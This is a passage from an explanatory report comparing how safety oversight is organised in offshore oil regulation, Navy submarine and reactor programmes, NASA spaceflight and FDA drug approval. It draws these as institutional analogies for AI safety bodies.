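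In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress could not stop a president from removing Federal Trade Commission members at will. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent, according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). A federal judge applied the same reasoning to the NTSB and dismissed Brown's case on 31 October. She accepted that Trump had broken the statutory limit on removals, but held that the limit could not bind him because board members perform executive functions, including investigating accidents, according to RedState's *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (2026). She also found that Brown had not adequately supported his claim of discrimination.

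The ruling probably weakens the similar protection Congress gave members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It would also make it harder for Congress to stop presidents from dismissing the head of the American AI centre.

So far the NTSB still seems willing to criticise federal agencies. In January 2026, after Brown's dismissal, the three remaining members blamed the FAA and the Army, and Homendy criticised the lack of progress again a month after the Supreme Court's ruling. Congress can still require the board to decide its findings in public, so a member who wanted to soften a finding would have to argue for the change in front of the victims' families.

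## Offshore oil in Britain, Norway and the United States

Britain, Norway and the United States each once had a single government body that licensed offshore oil drilling and policed its safety. Britain moved the safety work to a separate body in 1991, Norway in 2004 and the United States in 2011. Britain and the United States acted after disasters, but Norway had not had a recent one. In July 2026 the American government ordered its licensing and safety agencies to merge again.

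### Piper Alpha

On the evening of 6 July 1988, the night shift on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by Occidental Petroleum, started a pump whose safety valve the day shift had removed for maintenance. The day shift had covered the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. The platform used written permits to track such jobs, but the night shift didn't know the valve was missing. Condensate, a light and highly flammable liquid, escaped and exploded. About twenty minutes later, the fire burst a high-pressure pipeline carrying gas from another platform.

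The disaster killed 167 people, two of them rescuers. Most of the dead had gathered in the accommodation block to wait for helicopters, which could not land because of the smoke. Consultants had warned Occidental that the platform might not survive a fire fed by one of the gas pipelines.

The Department of Energy, which also promoted North Sea production, had inspected Piper Alpha the month before the disaster. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, called the department's inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use" as a test of safety management. The department was short of inspectors, and they mostly checked equipment against detailed rules.

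In November 1990 Cullen recommended moving offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulated workplaces on land. Two trade unionists on a government committee had proposed this ten years earlier, but the majority preferred to leave the work with the department. Conflict of interest was one argument for the move, but Cullen gave more weight to how differently the two bodies regulated. The HSE had specialists in major hazards and preferred to set goals and make companies show how they would meet them. The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations, and the HSE took over in April 1991.

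### How a safety case works

Cullen also wanted every operator to write a safety case. Under regulations that Britain introduced in 1992 and has since revised, nobody may operate an offshore installation in British waters until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

The operator first lists everything that could cause a major accident, such as a blowout, a burst pipeline or a collision with a ship. It estimates how often each might happen and how many people it would kill. It must then show that it has made the risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking any further precaution unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

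Suppose a gas pipeline under a platform has about a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of bursting and killing 50 people, and the platform has 20 years left to run. The expected number of deaths is 50 × 20 / 10,000, or 0.1. An undersea shut-off valve that removed 90% of the risk would prevent 0.09 deaths on average. At £2 million for each death prevented, roughly the value British officials use, the benefit is £180,000. The operator could not reject a £300,000 valve merely because it cost more than the benefit. But if the regulator expected operators to spend up to ten times the benefit, or £1.8 million, a £5 million valve would be too expensive.

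The result depends heavily on how often the pipeline would burst, which nobody can measure directly. If it would burst once in 1,000 years, the same reasoning would justify spending up to £18 million. The operator both makes the estimate and pays for the valve, so the regulator needs engineers who can tell when the estimate is too optimistic.

The operator consults the workers' safety representatives, has independent specialists verify the most important equipment, and submits the case at least six months before production starts. The case must also describe where people would shelter from a fire and how they would escape. The regulator's specialists question the assumptions and can refuse to accept the case. Acceptance does not guarantee safety, and the operator remains responsible. Once the case is accepted, the operator must follow its procedures, and inspectors visit to check. The operator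 must submit major changes for acceptance before making them, and review the whole case at least every five years.

Occidental never had to explain in writing how its workers would survive a burst gas pipeline, and a safety case would have forced it to try. But an operator can write a convincing document and then neglect its platform. After inspecting nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007, the HSE reported that equipment was often in poor condition.

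A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people, although contractors had recently completed a safety case for it. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the main dangers. Its writers had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated it as a paperwork exercise.

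Britain has had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988. But it changed the regulator and the rules at almost the same time, and companies had their own reasons to be more careful, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the separation.

### Norway separates without a disaster

The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, founded in 1972, managed the country's oil resources and supervised offshore safety. From the late 1970s it reported to the oil ministry on resources and to the ministry responsible for labour on safety. The oil minister, who had an interest in higher production, therefore had no authority over the agency's safety work.

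In March 1980 the *Alexander L. Kielland*, a floating accommodation rig, capsized and killed 123 people. Norway tightened its rules and made companies responsible for checking their own compliance, while the directorate supervised how they did it. Norway did not have another platform disaster on that scale during the next 24 years under the combined agency.

On 1 January 2004 the government nevertheless moved the safety staff into a new Petroleum Safety Authority, still under the ministry responsible for labour. This was part of a wider reform meant to give each regulator a clear purpose, so that none had to balance conflicting ones. The two bodies continued to share a building in Stavanger.

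Less than eleven months later, gas blew out of the sea bed beneath Snorre A, a platform operated by Statoil, with more than 200 people on board. The crew regained control and nobody died. The new authority identified 28 breaches of the rules and called the incident one of the most serious in Norwegian waters. The state owned most of Statoil, so publishing these findings was good evidence of the authority's independence. The old directorate might have published them too, since its safety staff had become the new authority.

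Norway's auditor general found in 2019 that the Petroleum Safety Authority did not always check whether companies had fixed the faults it had identified, and that it was slow to use its stronger powers. Norway renamed the agency the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority in 2024 because its work by then included offshore wind and carbon storage.

### The American agency with three jobs

James Watt, President Ronald Reagan's interior secretary, created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982, mainly to improve the collection of the government's oil royalties rather than to improve safety. The US Geological Survey, a scientific agency, had been collecting the royalties so badly that an independent commission put the losses at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Carrigan writes in *Reform in Real Time* that most commentators who had doubts about the new agency wanted it to have more functions.

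Staff at the Minerals Management Service (MMS) estimated where oil lay under the sea bed and auctioned leases to companies. They then reviewed the companies' plans, issued drilling permits and inspected the rigs. Once oil was flowing, other staff collected the government's share of its value. Mulligan (2011), in *Case Study*, puts this revenue at $13 billion a year and the offshore staff at about 900. In *Oil and Gas Leasing on the Outer Continental Shelf*, MMS described its mission as managing mineral revenues and offshore energy. It mentioned protecting people and the environment only as something it did in the course of this work.

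The accident record made the arrangement look successful for most of the time it was in place. Companies spilled about 121,000 barrels of oil in American offshore waters in the 35 years to 2009, compared with more than 430,000 in the ten years before that. In early April 2010 President Barack Obama said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills".

### What the Deepwater Horizon commission found

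On 20 April 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP off Louisiana, lost control of the Macondo well. The resulting explosion killed 11 workers. Engineers capped the well in July, after about 4.9 million barrels of oil had escaped, roughly 40 times the amount spilled in the previous 35 years.

Obama appointed the independent National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which reported in January 2011. It found that mistakes by BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean were the immediate cause of the spill. It also said that complacency had affected the government as well as the industry.

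The crew had misread a negative-pressure test, in which workers reduce the pressure inside a well to see whether oil or gas leaks in. MMS did not require this test or say how to do it, according to the National Commission report. It also had no detailed rules for testing the cement that was supposed to seal the well.

The commission thought MMS's combined roles had contributed to these gaps. "From birth, MMS had a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling," it wrote, in a passage quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. The commission found that making one office responsible for both leasing and safety had caused "a confusion of goals" and left MMS more open to outside pressure. But it also said MMS did not deserve all the blame, because industry, members of Congress and several administrations had resisted or failed to support stricter oversight.

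Without waiting for the commission, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered MMS split into three bodies on 19 May 2010, while oil was still pouring into the Gulf of Mexico. The Office of Natural Resources Revenue, which collects royalties, opened that October under a different assistant secretary. A year later the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took over safety. These two bureaus had separate directors and budgets but reported to the same assistant secretary, who was therefore still responsible for both leasing and safety.

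### Carrigan's challenge

Christopher Carrigan, a political scientist, doubts that combining these jobs explains the failure. MMS already kept them further apart than its critics implied. Its revenue staff worked in Colorado and were mostly finance and business professionals, while most of its engineers and inspectors were in Louisiana.

Its worst scandal also happened in the revenue division. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that nine employees in a group of about 50 had accepted gifts from oil companies, and that two of them had sexual relationships with industry contacts. After the spill, many people took the scandal as evidence that safety inspectors were corrupt. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) summarises Carrigan's reply that the misconduct largely occurred in a unit separate from the regulators.

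Carrigan also points out that revenue collection was working too poorly to dominate safety. The two divisions had so much trouble sharing production data that royalties suffered. Between 1986 and 2009 Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), published 34 reports on MMS's revenue work and only seven on its offshore management. He thinks MMS was responding to politicians and the public, who wanted more drilling. In wider research he found that agencies combining regulation with other work perform worse on average, but he thinks this may be due to the difficulty of coordinating the work as well as to conflicting goals.

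The commission's evidence on budgets supports him. Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government* quotes the complaint "We were starved" from the commission's hearings. In the Gulf of Mexico, MMS had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities. After the spill, the American Petroleum Institute and five other industry associations asked Congress to give the regulator more money, partly because companies wanted someone to process their permits.

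MMS also lacked expertise. The U.S. House of Representatives heard in 2010 that MMS had struggled to recruit engineers and inspectors while drilling moved into much deeper water. The acting inspector general told Congress that the agency's regulations on investigating accidents were only five short paragraphs long (Oil & Gas Journal's *DOI's in-house watchdog studying MMS operating gaps*). A separate safety agency paying government salaries would have had the same trouble competing with oil companies for engineers.

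The evidence on political pressure is stronger still. From 1982 to 1995, MMS testified at 22 congressional hearings that dealt substantially with regulation. From 1996 to 2009, it testified at one such hearing, which was mainly about drilling on land. Every relevant law that Congress passed from 1995 to 2009 aimed mostly to encourage offshore exploration or raise more revenue. *Why Agencies Fail*, a blog post about the former head of MMS's Gulf office, argues that the agency was doing what the region's members of Congress expected when it sped up permits.

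MMS had also wanted at least one important reform, which suggests that it cared about more than revenue. In the early 1990s it began working with the petroleum institute on safety management systems, which are companies' written plans for finding and controlling hazards. It started to write a rule in 2006, but the plans became compulsory only after the spill.

But Carrigan defends the revenue collectors more convincingly than the leasing staff. By his own account, MMS put leasing and regulation in one closely connected division near the Gulf. Its managers both sold drilling rights and decided how safely companies had to drill. Honigsberg (2011), in *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster*, goes much further and claims that Watt's reorganisation led directly to the spill. That is hard to accept because MMS operated for 28 years without a disaster on this scale. More plausibly,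 the leasing work made the regulators less willing to resist political pressure that would have existed anyway.

The commission also found that from 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. By then, Britain and Norway had separated safety regulation from leasing and made companies justify their own safety arrangements, while American inspectors worked mainly from a list of rules. The comparison suggests that regulation matters, but it can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the regulator's position in government.

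### What the American split changed

Two of the most important reforms came before leasing and safety regulation were given to separate agencies. In October 2010 the interim agency, which still did both jobs, issued new rules on well design and blowout preventers and made safety management plans compulsory. So an agency that did both jobs could regulate more strictly once its political leaders wanted it to.

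Dividing the agency took almost a year and a half. The Obama administration obtained $29 million in emergency funds and then asked for another $91 million, to strengthen oversight and pay for the reorganisation. A task force found 49 points where one new bureau would depend on the other. For example, the safety bureau would need to know what the leasing bureau had approved.

The bureaus coped with the split by sharing a computer system and an office in New Orleans, and a senior official told the GAO that staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle problems. Carrigan concludes that the split was largely symbolic. He thinks this did some good, because it satisfied the demand for action without committing the government to a design chosen in a panic. Less generously, the split may have let politicians claim to have solved a problem they had helped to cause.

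Auditors found that the inspectors' problems outlasted MMS. In December 2010 the department's inspector general reported that the interim agency's inspectors were overwhelmed and poorly trained, and that some supervisors did not support them enough against industry influence, according to SEJ's *Report Finds Oil-Drilling Inspectors in Disarray*. In 2016 the GAO reported that the separate safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight and still used pre-spill procedures to investigate accidents.

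The commission had asked Congress to go further than Salazar's reorganisation and create an independent safety agency within the Interior Department, led by a technical expert whose fixed term would extend beyond a change of president. Congress did not create the agency.

### The merger of 2026

The first Trump administration considered reuniting the two bureaus, and the second announced on 3 April 2026 that it would do so. On 10 July, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order creating the Marine Minerals Administration, which leases the sea bed and regulates safety under one director. The revenue office stays separate, so the government has kept the part of the 2010 reform that Carrigan thought changed least.

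The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* gives duplication as the main reason for the merger. The two bureaus had separate leaders, administrators and computer systems, although their regional offices were already in the same cities. An industry association had complained of inconsistencies and delays in dealing with both bureaus (Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM*). Jim Noe, a lawyer who works on energy policy, said the merger came from a long-discussed wish for efficiency, not from oil industry pressure (Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge*, 2026).

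Burgum's order also claims that reviews of the disaster blamed failures by companies, not defects in how MMS was organised. This is only half true, because the commission blamed the companies first but also called for fundamental reform of the regulator's structure to protect its political autonomy. The order says the merger will help advance the president's "energy dominance" policy, the kind of goal the commission wanted to keep out of safety decisions.

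The administration's budget proposal would cut the two bureaus' combined staff by 20%. Burgum told Congress that he wanted "more inspectors" and that he was centralising support jobs such as communications and information technology. The merged agency could free up money for inspectors by closing duplicate offices, but whether it does so depends on the budget. A House spending bill would cut the leasing bureau's funding by 20% and the safety bureau's by 11%.

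The commission's lead investigator called the merger plan "exceedingly reckless". Walter Cruickshank, a former offshore regulator, thought a well-designed agency could still focus on safety, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, 2026). In July, Huffman and three other Democrats asked the GAO to investigate whether the merger would weaken oversight.

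The new agency's most visible work so far has been to promote drilling and mining. In August the department used the agency to propose changes to the rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic, in the name of energy dominance. In November the agency held its first auction of sea bed for mining, at 20 cents an acre (The Maritime Executive, *Trump Administration Auctions Deep Sea Mining Areas at 20 Cents Per Acre*, 2026). Neither action shows that inspections have suffered. The two bureaus carried out about 12,000 inspections in 2025, and a sharp fall in that number would be an early warning that safety work was suffering.

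The director has until April 2027 to decide who in the agency has authority over safety, and until July to report on inspections. Because Congress never wrote the 2010 separation into law, Burgum could reverse it with a four-page order, and a later secretary could restore it the same way.

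## Safety authorities inside the US Navy and NASA

The US Navy and NASA both use the machines whose safety they check. No outside regulator licenses a submarine's hull or a NASA spacecraft, so the only people who can stop one from leaving are colleagues of the people who want it to go. This arrangement is the closest to a safety unit inside a larger AI body. The Navy gave its engineers the power to stop a submarine from leaving after one sank in 1963. NASA tried something similar only after losing two space shuttles, and soon changed it.

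### The loss of USS Thresher

On 10 April 1963, USS Thresher, the first of a new class of nuclear submarines, sank during a deep test dive in the Atlantic, killing all 129 people on board. Nobody knows the exact cause. The Navy thinks a pipe joint failed in the engine room and seawater sprayed the electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. The crew tried to surface by blowing air into the ballast tanks, but ice probably blocked the air pipes.

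Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last visit to the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the testing did not delay the ship. They found that 14% were below standard, but Thresher still went to sea. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the same rate across all the joints would have meant more than 400 bad ones.

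The Navy restricted the depth of all its submarines and in June 1963 created a submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE.

### What SUBSAFE covers and what counts as proof

SUBSAFE aims only to keep water out of a submarine and to get the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. Other Navy programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. SUBSAFE doesn't aim to ensure that a mission succeeds, although Sullivan, then in charge of the Navy's ship design, called that a side benefit. Each submarine has books of diagrams marking which parts are inside the SUBSAFE boundary, so a worker can look up whether the strict rules apply to a particular valve.

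Inside the boundary, the Navy accepts only what it calls objective quality evidence, which means records made when the work was done and signed by the person who did it, such as a weld form or a pressure test result. If the record is missing, the Navy won't certify the work, however good it is. The records cover design, materials, construction and testing, and the Navy keeps them for the life of the submarine. Anyone who later opens a certified system for repair has to document the job and prove again that the system meets the requirements.

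Auditors inspect a sample of the work on each submarine before it sails. They also visit the shipyards, the fleet and the Navy's headquarters to check how people work. But auditors who rely on records can miss a forgery. From 1985 to 2017, the chief metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls, affecting about half the steel the foundry made for the Navy. A colleague eventually noticed the altered results. Prosecutors did not claim that any hull had failed.

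### A request to depart from the rules

In 2003, Sullivan described the decisions as shared among three offices in the Naval Sea Systems Command, which builds and maintains the Navy's ships. A programme manager runs the work on a group of submarines and is responsible for its cost and schedule. The technical authority is a group of senior engineers, each with a formal warrant to set the requirements in one subject. The Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office manages SUBSAFE and audits everyone else.

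Suppose a submarine is near the end of an overhaul when an inspector finds that the wall of a seawater valve is slightly thinner than the drawing allows. A new valve would take three months to arrive. The shipyard has to record the fault. The programme manager can wait for the new valve or ask for a waiver, but cannot grant the waiver.

The request goes to the engineer whose warrant covers that kind of valve. The engineer works out what the thinner wall can withstand at full depth, discusses the risk with the other two offices, and either refuses the waiver or approves it, perhaps on condition that the crew inspects the valve more often. The engineer is accountable for that decision, but not for the three months' delay.

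The safety office checks that the right person approved the waiver, that the shipyard met any conditions, and that the signed record is in the submarine's file. It doesn't repeat the engineer's calculations. The programme manager then presents the complete file to a senior certifying official, with the technical authority and the safety office present. Any of the three can stop the process until somebody resolves the problem. If none of them objects, the submarine goes on sea trials, usually with some of its designers and senior managers on board, and a second review follows before the Navy allows unrestricted operations.

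The three offices were not completely separate in 2003. The safety office and the technical authority's submarine representative both belonged to the Undersea Warfare Directorate, whose head certified submarines after an overhaul. However, a different directorate had the final say on technical requirements, so the certifying official could not relax them alone to save time.

### The record before and after

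Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men on board. If submarines had continued to sink at random at the earlier rate, the chance of losing no more than one in those 40 years would have been about one in 40,000.

That comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because many of the early losses were of primitive boats and the loss rate had fallen long before 1963. After the Second World War, the Navy lost only two submarines before Thresher, one to a battery fire in 1949 and one to a collision in 1958. Thresher and Scorpion bring the total to four between 1945 and 2003. If the risk had been constant over that period, there would have been about a 9% chance that at least three of the four losses happened before SUBSAFE began. Luck is therefore a possible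 explanation for the lower loss rate under SUBSAFE, though not the most likely one.

The Navy does not count the loss of Scorpion as a failure of the SUBSAFE programme. According to Sullivan, Scorpion was not SUBSAFE certified, and the evidence indicates that the programme would not have prevented its loss. The claim about prevention is less certain, because the Navy's court of inquiry could not establish why Scorpion sank. The lack of certification also reflects badly on the Navy, which was still sending an uncertified submarine to sea five years after the loss of Thresher.

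The survival of USS San Francisco is better evidence. In January 2005 the submarine hit an undersea mountain at high speed near Guam. The collision killed one sailor and tore open the forward ballast tanks, but the pressure hull held and the crew brought the submarine to the surface.

It is harder to say how much the three-way division of authority contributed. The safety office became an independent organisation only in September 1985, when the Navy had already gone 17 years without losing a submarine. For most of that time, the Navy had relied on strict requirements, signed records and audits. It strengthened the office because these practices were slipping. Reviewers in the mid-1980s found that people had grown complacent with success and begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 made the Navy take the review more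 seriously.

Sullivan's main worry in 2003 was staffing. The command had hired more than 1,000 engineers since 1998, but so many others had left that its net gain was only 300, and it was under orders to shrink.

### Naval Reactors

The Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, known as Naval Reactors, is a joint office of the Navy and the Department of Energy. It designs the reactors, oversees their construction, trains the crews, sets the operating rules and disposes of the waste. By 2003 it had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). The true accident rate is therefore very probably below one in 1,800 reactor-years.

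Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the programme in the late 1940s and led it until 1982. His successors serve for at least eight years, whereas most officers change jobs every two or three. A director who approves a shortcut will probably still be in charge when it causes trouble. The long term also means a director can outlast a president or Navy secretary who wants results sooner. The programme records the reason for every technical requirement, so later engineers know what they would lose by changing one.

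The director also expects to hear disagreement. If nobody at a meeting objects, the managers have to look for the flaws themselves. Contractors make their recommendations in formal reports reviewed by other experts, not in slides. Since 1996 the programme has taught more than 5,000 of its people about the decision to launch Challenger.

Naval Reactors combines safety and development about as completely as the old Atomic Energy Commission did, and makes the engineers who own the design responsible for its safety. It is therefore a difficult case for the argument that the two must be in different organisations. Milton Shaw, who ran the Commission's reactor development and censored its safety reports, had trained under Rickover, so Rickover's training was not enough by itself. Naval Reactors has one customer, whose sailors sleep near the reactor, and no industry to promote. A speaker from the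 programme told a federal nuclear safety board that the programme's lessons "may not transfer" to organisations with different missions, cultures and leaders, according to a transcript published by the U.S. Department of Energy (2003).

### Challenger and the safety office

NASA had safety staff from its early years, but the programmes they checked usually paid for them. After a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule in 1967, Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts, and told NASA to set up separate safety offices. Funding for these offices remained tied to the programmes.

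On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The night before, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets had argued that the cold could stop a rubber seal from working, but their managers had overruled them. No NASA safety official took part in that discussion. The presidential commission that investigated, led by William Rogers, described NASA's safety programme as silent. It recommended a new safety office whose head would report to NASA's administrator and have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency.

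NASA opened the office within six months, but its head could only set policy. Safety staff at the field centres, where people prepared the shuttles, still got most of their money from the programmes. Congress's auditors concluded in 1990 that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization" and recommended paying the staff centrally. NASA had still not done this 13 years later.

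In 1996 NASA handed most shuttle operations to a single contractor to save money. The agency moved from "oversight", in which its own inspectors checked the work, to "insight", in which it relied more on reviews and statistics. It dropped tens of thousands of compulsory government inspections. The advisory panel reviewed the contract that year and found no unacceptable new risks. By 1999, after several close calls, another team was warning that cost cutting had eroded NASA's ability to manage risk.

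### What the Columbia investigators found

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, which could have shown that the shuttle was in danger, but shuttle managers refused. The engineers then had to show the danger without pictures, and they used a computer model designed for debris about 400 times smaller. On 1 February Columbia broke up on its way home, and all seven astronauts died.

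The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam. The shuttle programme controlled the schedule, the budget, the technical requirements and the waivers to them. Programmes paid the field centres for safety staff, so a manager with a tight budget could pay for less checking. One official at the Johnson Space Center in Houston advised the programme on safety and also reviewed its safety for headquarters, so he was assessing his own work. The safety representatives in the meetings about the foam said very little.

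NASA also granted waivers far more freely than the Navy. It listed 4,222 shuttle components whose failure could destroy the spacecraft and kill the crew, and had issued waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. NASA ran an anonymous reporting system for its employees' safety concerns, similar to the one it ran for the country's pilots, but employees still struggled to get dissenting views to senior managers.

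The board's main remedy was an independent technical authority. Only its engineers would be able to waive the shuttle's technical requirements. They would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would pay them directly. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own funding and direct command of the shuttle programme's safety staff.

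The board took as models SUBSAFE, Naval Reactors and the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks launches for the Air Force. The Air Force launches it verified failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how new the rockets were.

Others put more weight on habits than on reporting lines. Historians in NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) discuss what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called "the normalization of deviance", in which people became more willing to accept seal erosion and foam strikes each time they occurred without disaster. An independent engineer who attended the same meetings for years could get used to foam strikes too. But the board's remedy takes this into account, because an engineer who must sign a waiver has to justify it, and earlier flights without disaster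 are a weak justification.

SpaceNews reported that the board's chairman, Harold Gehman, did not want safety to depend on senior managers stepping in once "cost and schedule pressures have resumed".

### What NASA built and then changed

NASA at first copied the Navy closely. It made its chief engineer the independent technical authority, who gave warrants to individual engineers for particular systems. It also opened an engineering and safety centre in Virginia that could run its own tests without asking a programme for money.

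Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in 2005, soon replaced the warrants. Under his system, headquarters officials for engineering, safety, and astronauts' health each hold technical authority. They delegate it, largely through the directors of the field centres, to people who work alongside each programme but are paid from outside its budget. This gave the authority to engineers who already knew the work. But a centre director also wants the centre's programmes to succeed, and the board had wanted a single body with no such interest.

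A programme manager who disagrees with a technical authority can appeal to more senior officials and finally to NASA's administrator, who is also responsible for the schedule. In June 2006 the administrator, Michael Griffin, settled such a dispute by overruling his chief engineer and his safety chief, who opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off again. They accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle, and Discovery returned safely in July.

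One safe flight does not prove that Griffin made the right decision. The objections did reach him, which was an improvement on 1986 and 2003, when they had not reached the people at the top. But NASA's technical authorities could only advise him, whereas their Navy counterparts could have stopped a submarine from being certified.

### The Starliner flight

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station in June 2024. NASA was paying Boeing for transport in a capsule the agency had not designed, hoping to have a second company, besides SpaceX, that could carry crews. During the approach five thrusters failed, and the capsule could no longer move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of them and docked.

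NASA and Boeing argued over the summer about whether the astronauts should come home in the capsule. The people who doubted the capsule prevailed, but only after months of what one of them called "pushing a rock uphill", and NASA brought it back empty in September. Another thruster failed on the way down, leaving one backup. Losing that too would have killed anyone on board.

The Space Review's *We failed them* describes a report that NASA published in February 2026. Investigators interviewed 66 people and named three root causes: NASA knew too little about the capsule because its contract was hands-off, Boeing's engineering during the design was inadequate, and NASA's commercial crew programme accepted too much risk because it wanted two successful suppliers. Thrusters had also failed on both earlier test flights, and NASA had accepted the risk without solving the overheating problem. Some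 people felt that NASA had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. The Columbia board had made the same complaint 23 years earlier.

It was also unclear who was in charge, because NASA's crew programme, its space station programme and Boeing had overlapping roles, according to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026). NASA could have settled part of this by declaring a mishap, or a "high-visibility close call", soon after the docking, which would have given its safety office more responsibility for the investigation, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. NASA waited until it published the report, when it put the flight in its most serious category. The Columbia board had wanted the technical authority to decide what counted as an anomaly, and that arrangement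 might have prevented the delay.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel first commended NASA's handling of the Starliner flight, as Tribou reported in *Watchdog panel’s annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. A year later it called the failure to declare a mishap "a diffusion of safety accountability". To its credit, the panel changed its mind after further fact-finding. But it had also approved of the 1996 shuttle contract, and a part-time panel that depends on what NASA tells it may be slow to notice problems.

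NASA lists technical authority as one of the areas where the panel now sees the agency's biggest challenges. The panel wants a rule that requires mishaps to be declared promptly. It also wants contracts that give NASA enough access to judge a supplier's spacecraft, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. If a contract keeps the test data with the company, an engineer with the authority to refuse a waiver has little basis for deciding whether to refuse it.

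NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, accepted the Starliner findings and admitted that the wish for two suppliers had influenced engineering decisions. He is moving the agency back from insight to oversight and converting contractor posts to government jobs, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). He said no crew would fly on Starliner until engineers had found and corrected the causes of the faults. In June 2026 the next flight, planned without a crew, still had no date and was possibly up to a year away, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

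Closer oversight will take more engineers, and NASA has been losing them. Budget cuts led to early retirements and a hiring freeze in 2025. The panel expected the workforce to fall to about 15,000 by the end of 2026, which would be its smallest size since 1960.

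## Drug approval in the United States

A company must prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it in the United States. Without that proof, the drug stays off the market even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous. Researchers can measure the effects of review speed better in drug approval than in nuclear power or spaceflight, because the FDA has made hundreds of similar decisions and many of its mistakes eventually show up in patients.

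In 1992 Congress let drug companies pay for more reviewers in return for review deadlines, and reviews became much faster. A 2008 study found more safety problems in drugs approved just before a deadline. Another study published that year estimated that faster access benefited patients far more than it could have harmed them.

### How the FDA decides on a new drug

In 1938, Congress first required companies to show that their drugs were safe, after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, Congress also required evidence that a drug works.

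The company usually tests the drug on animals, then on a few dozen people to find a tolerable dose, then on perhaps a few hundred patients. The last trials, often with thousands of patients, compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. FDA doctors, statisticians and chemists then review the company's data. They typically redo the analysis from scratch so that the company's presentation doesn't sway them, as the physician Aaron Kesselheim explains in The Scientist's *New FDA Policies for Faster Drug Reviews Met with Mixed Reactions*. The FDA may also consult a committee of outside experts, though it can reject their advice. It approves the drug if the benefits outweigh the risks for the patients who would take it.

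Since the 1960s the FDA has normally asked for two convincing trials before approving a drug, with exceptions for rare diseases and some other cases. Marty Makary, who ran the agency until May 2026, announced that one would usually be enough.

Even a large trial can miss a rare danger. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that it will kill nobody in a trial where 3,000 people take it. The FDA therefore has to keep watching a drug after approving it.

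A 1997 law requires the FDA to promote public health by reviewing research "promptly and efficiently", but the agency has no mandate to help companies sell more drugs. Prompt review serves public health because a sick person can die from waiting for a good drug as well as from taking a bad one.

### Two kinds of mistake

The FDA can err by approving a drug that does more harm than good or by holding back one that would help patients on balance. Patients injured by an approved drug can often be identified, and they can sue the company and testify to Congress. Patients who die waiting for a drug die of the disease they already had, and their families may never learn that a treatment was under review. Only a statistical estimate can reveal these deaths, as with those from Japan's reactor shutdowns.

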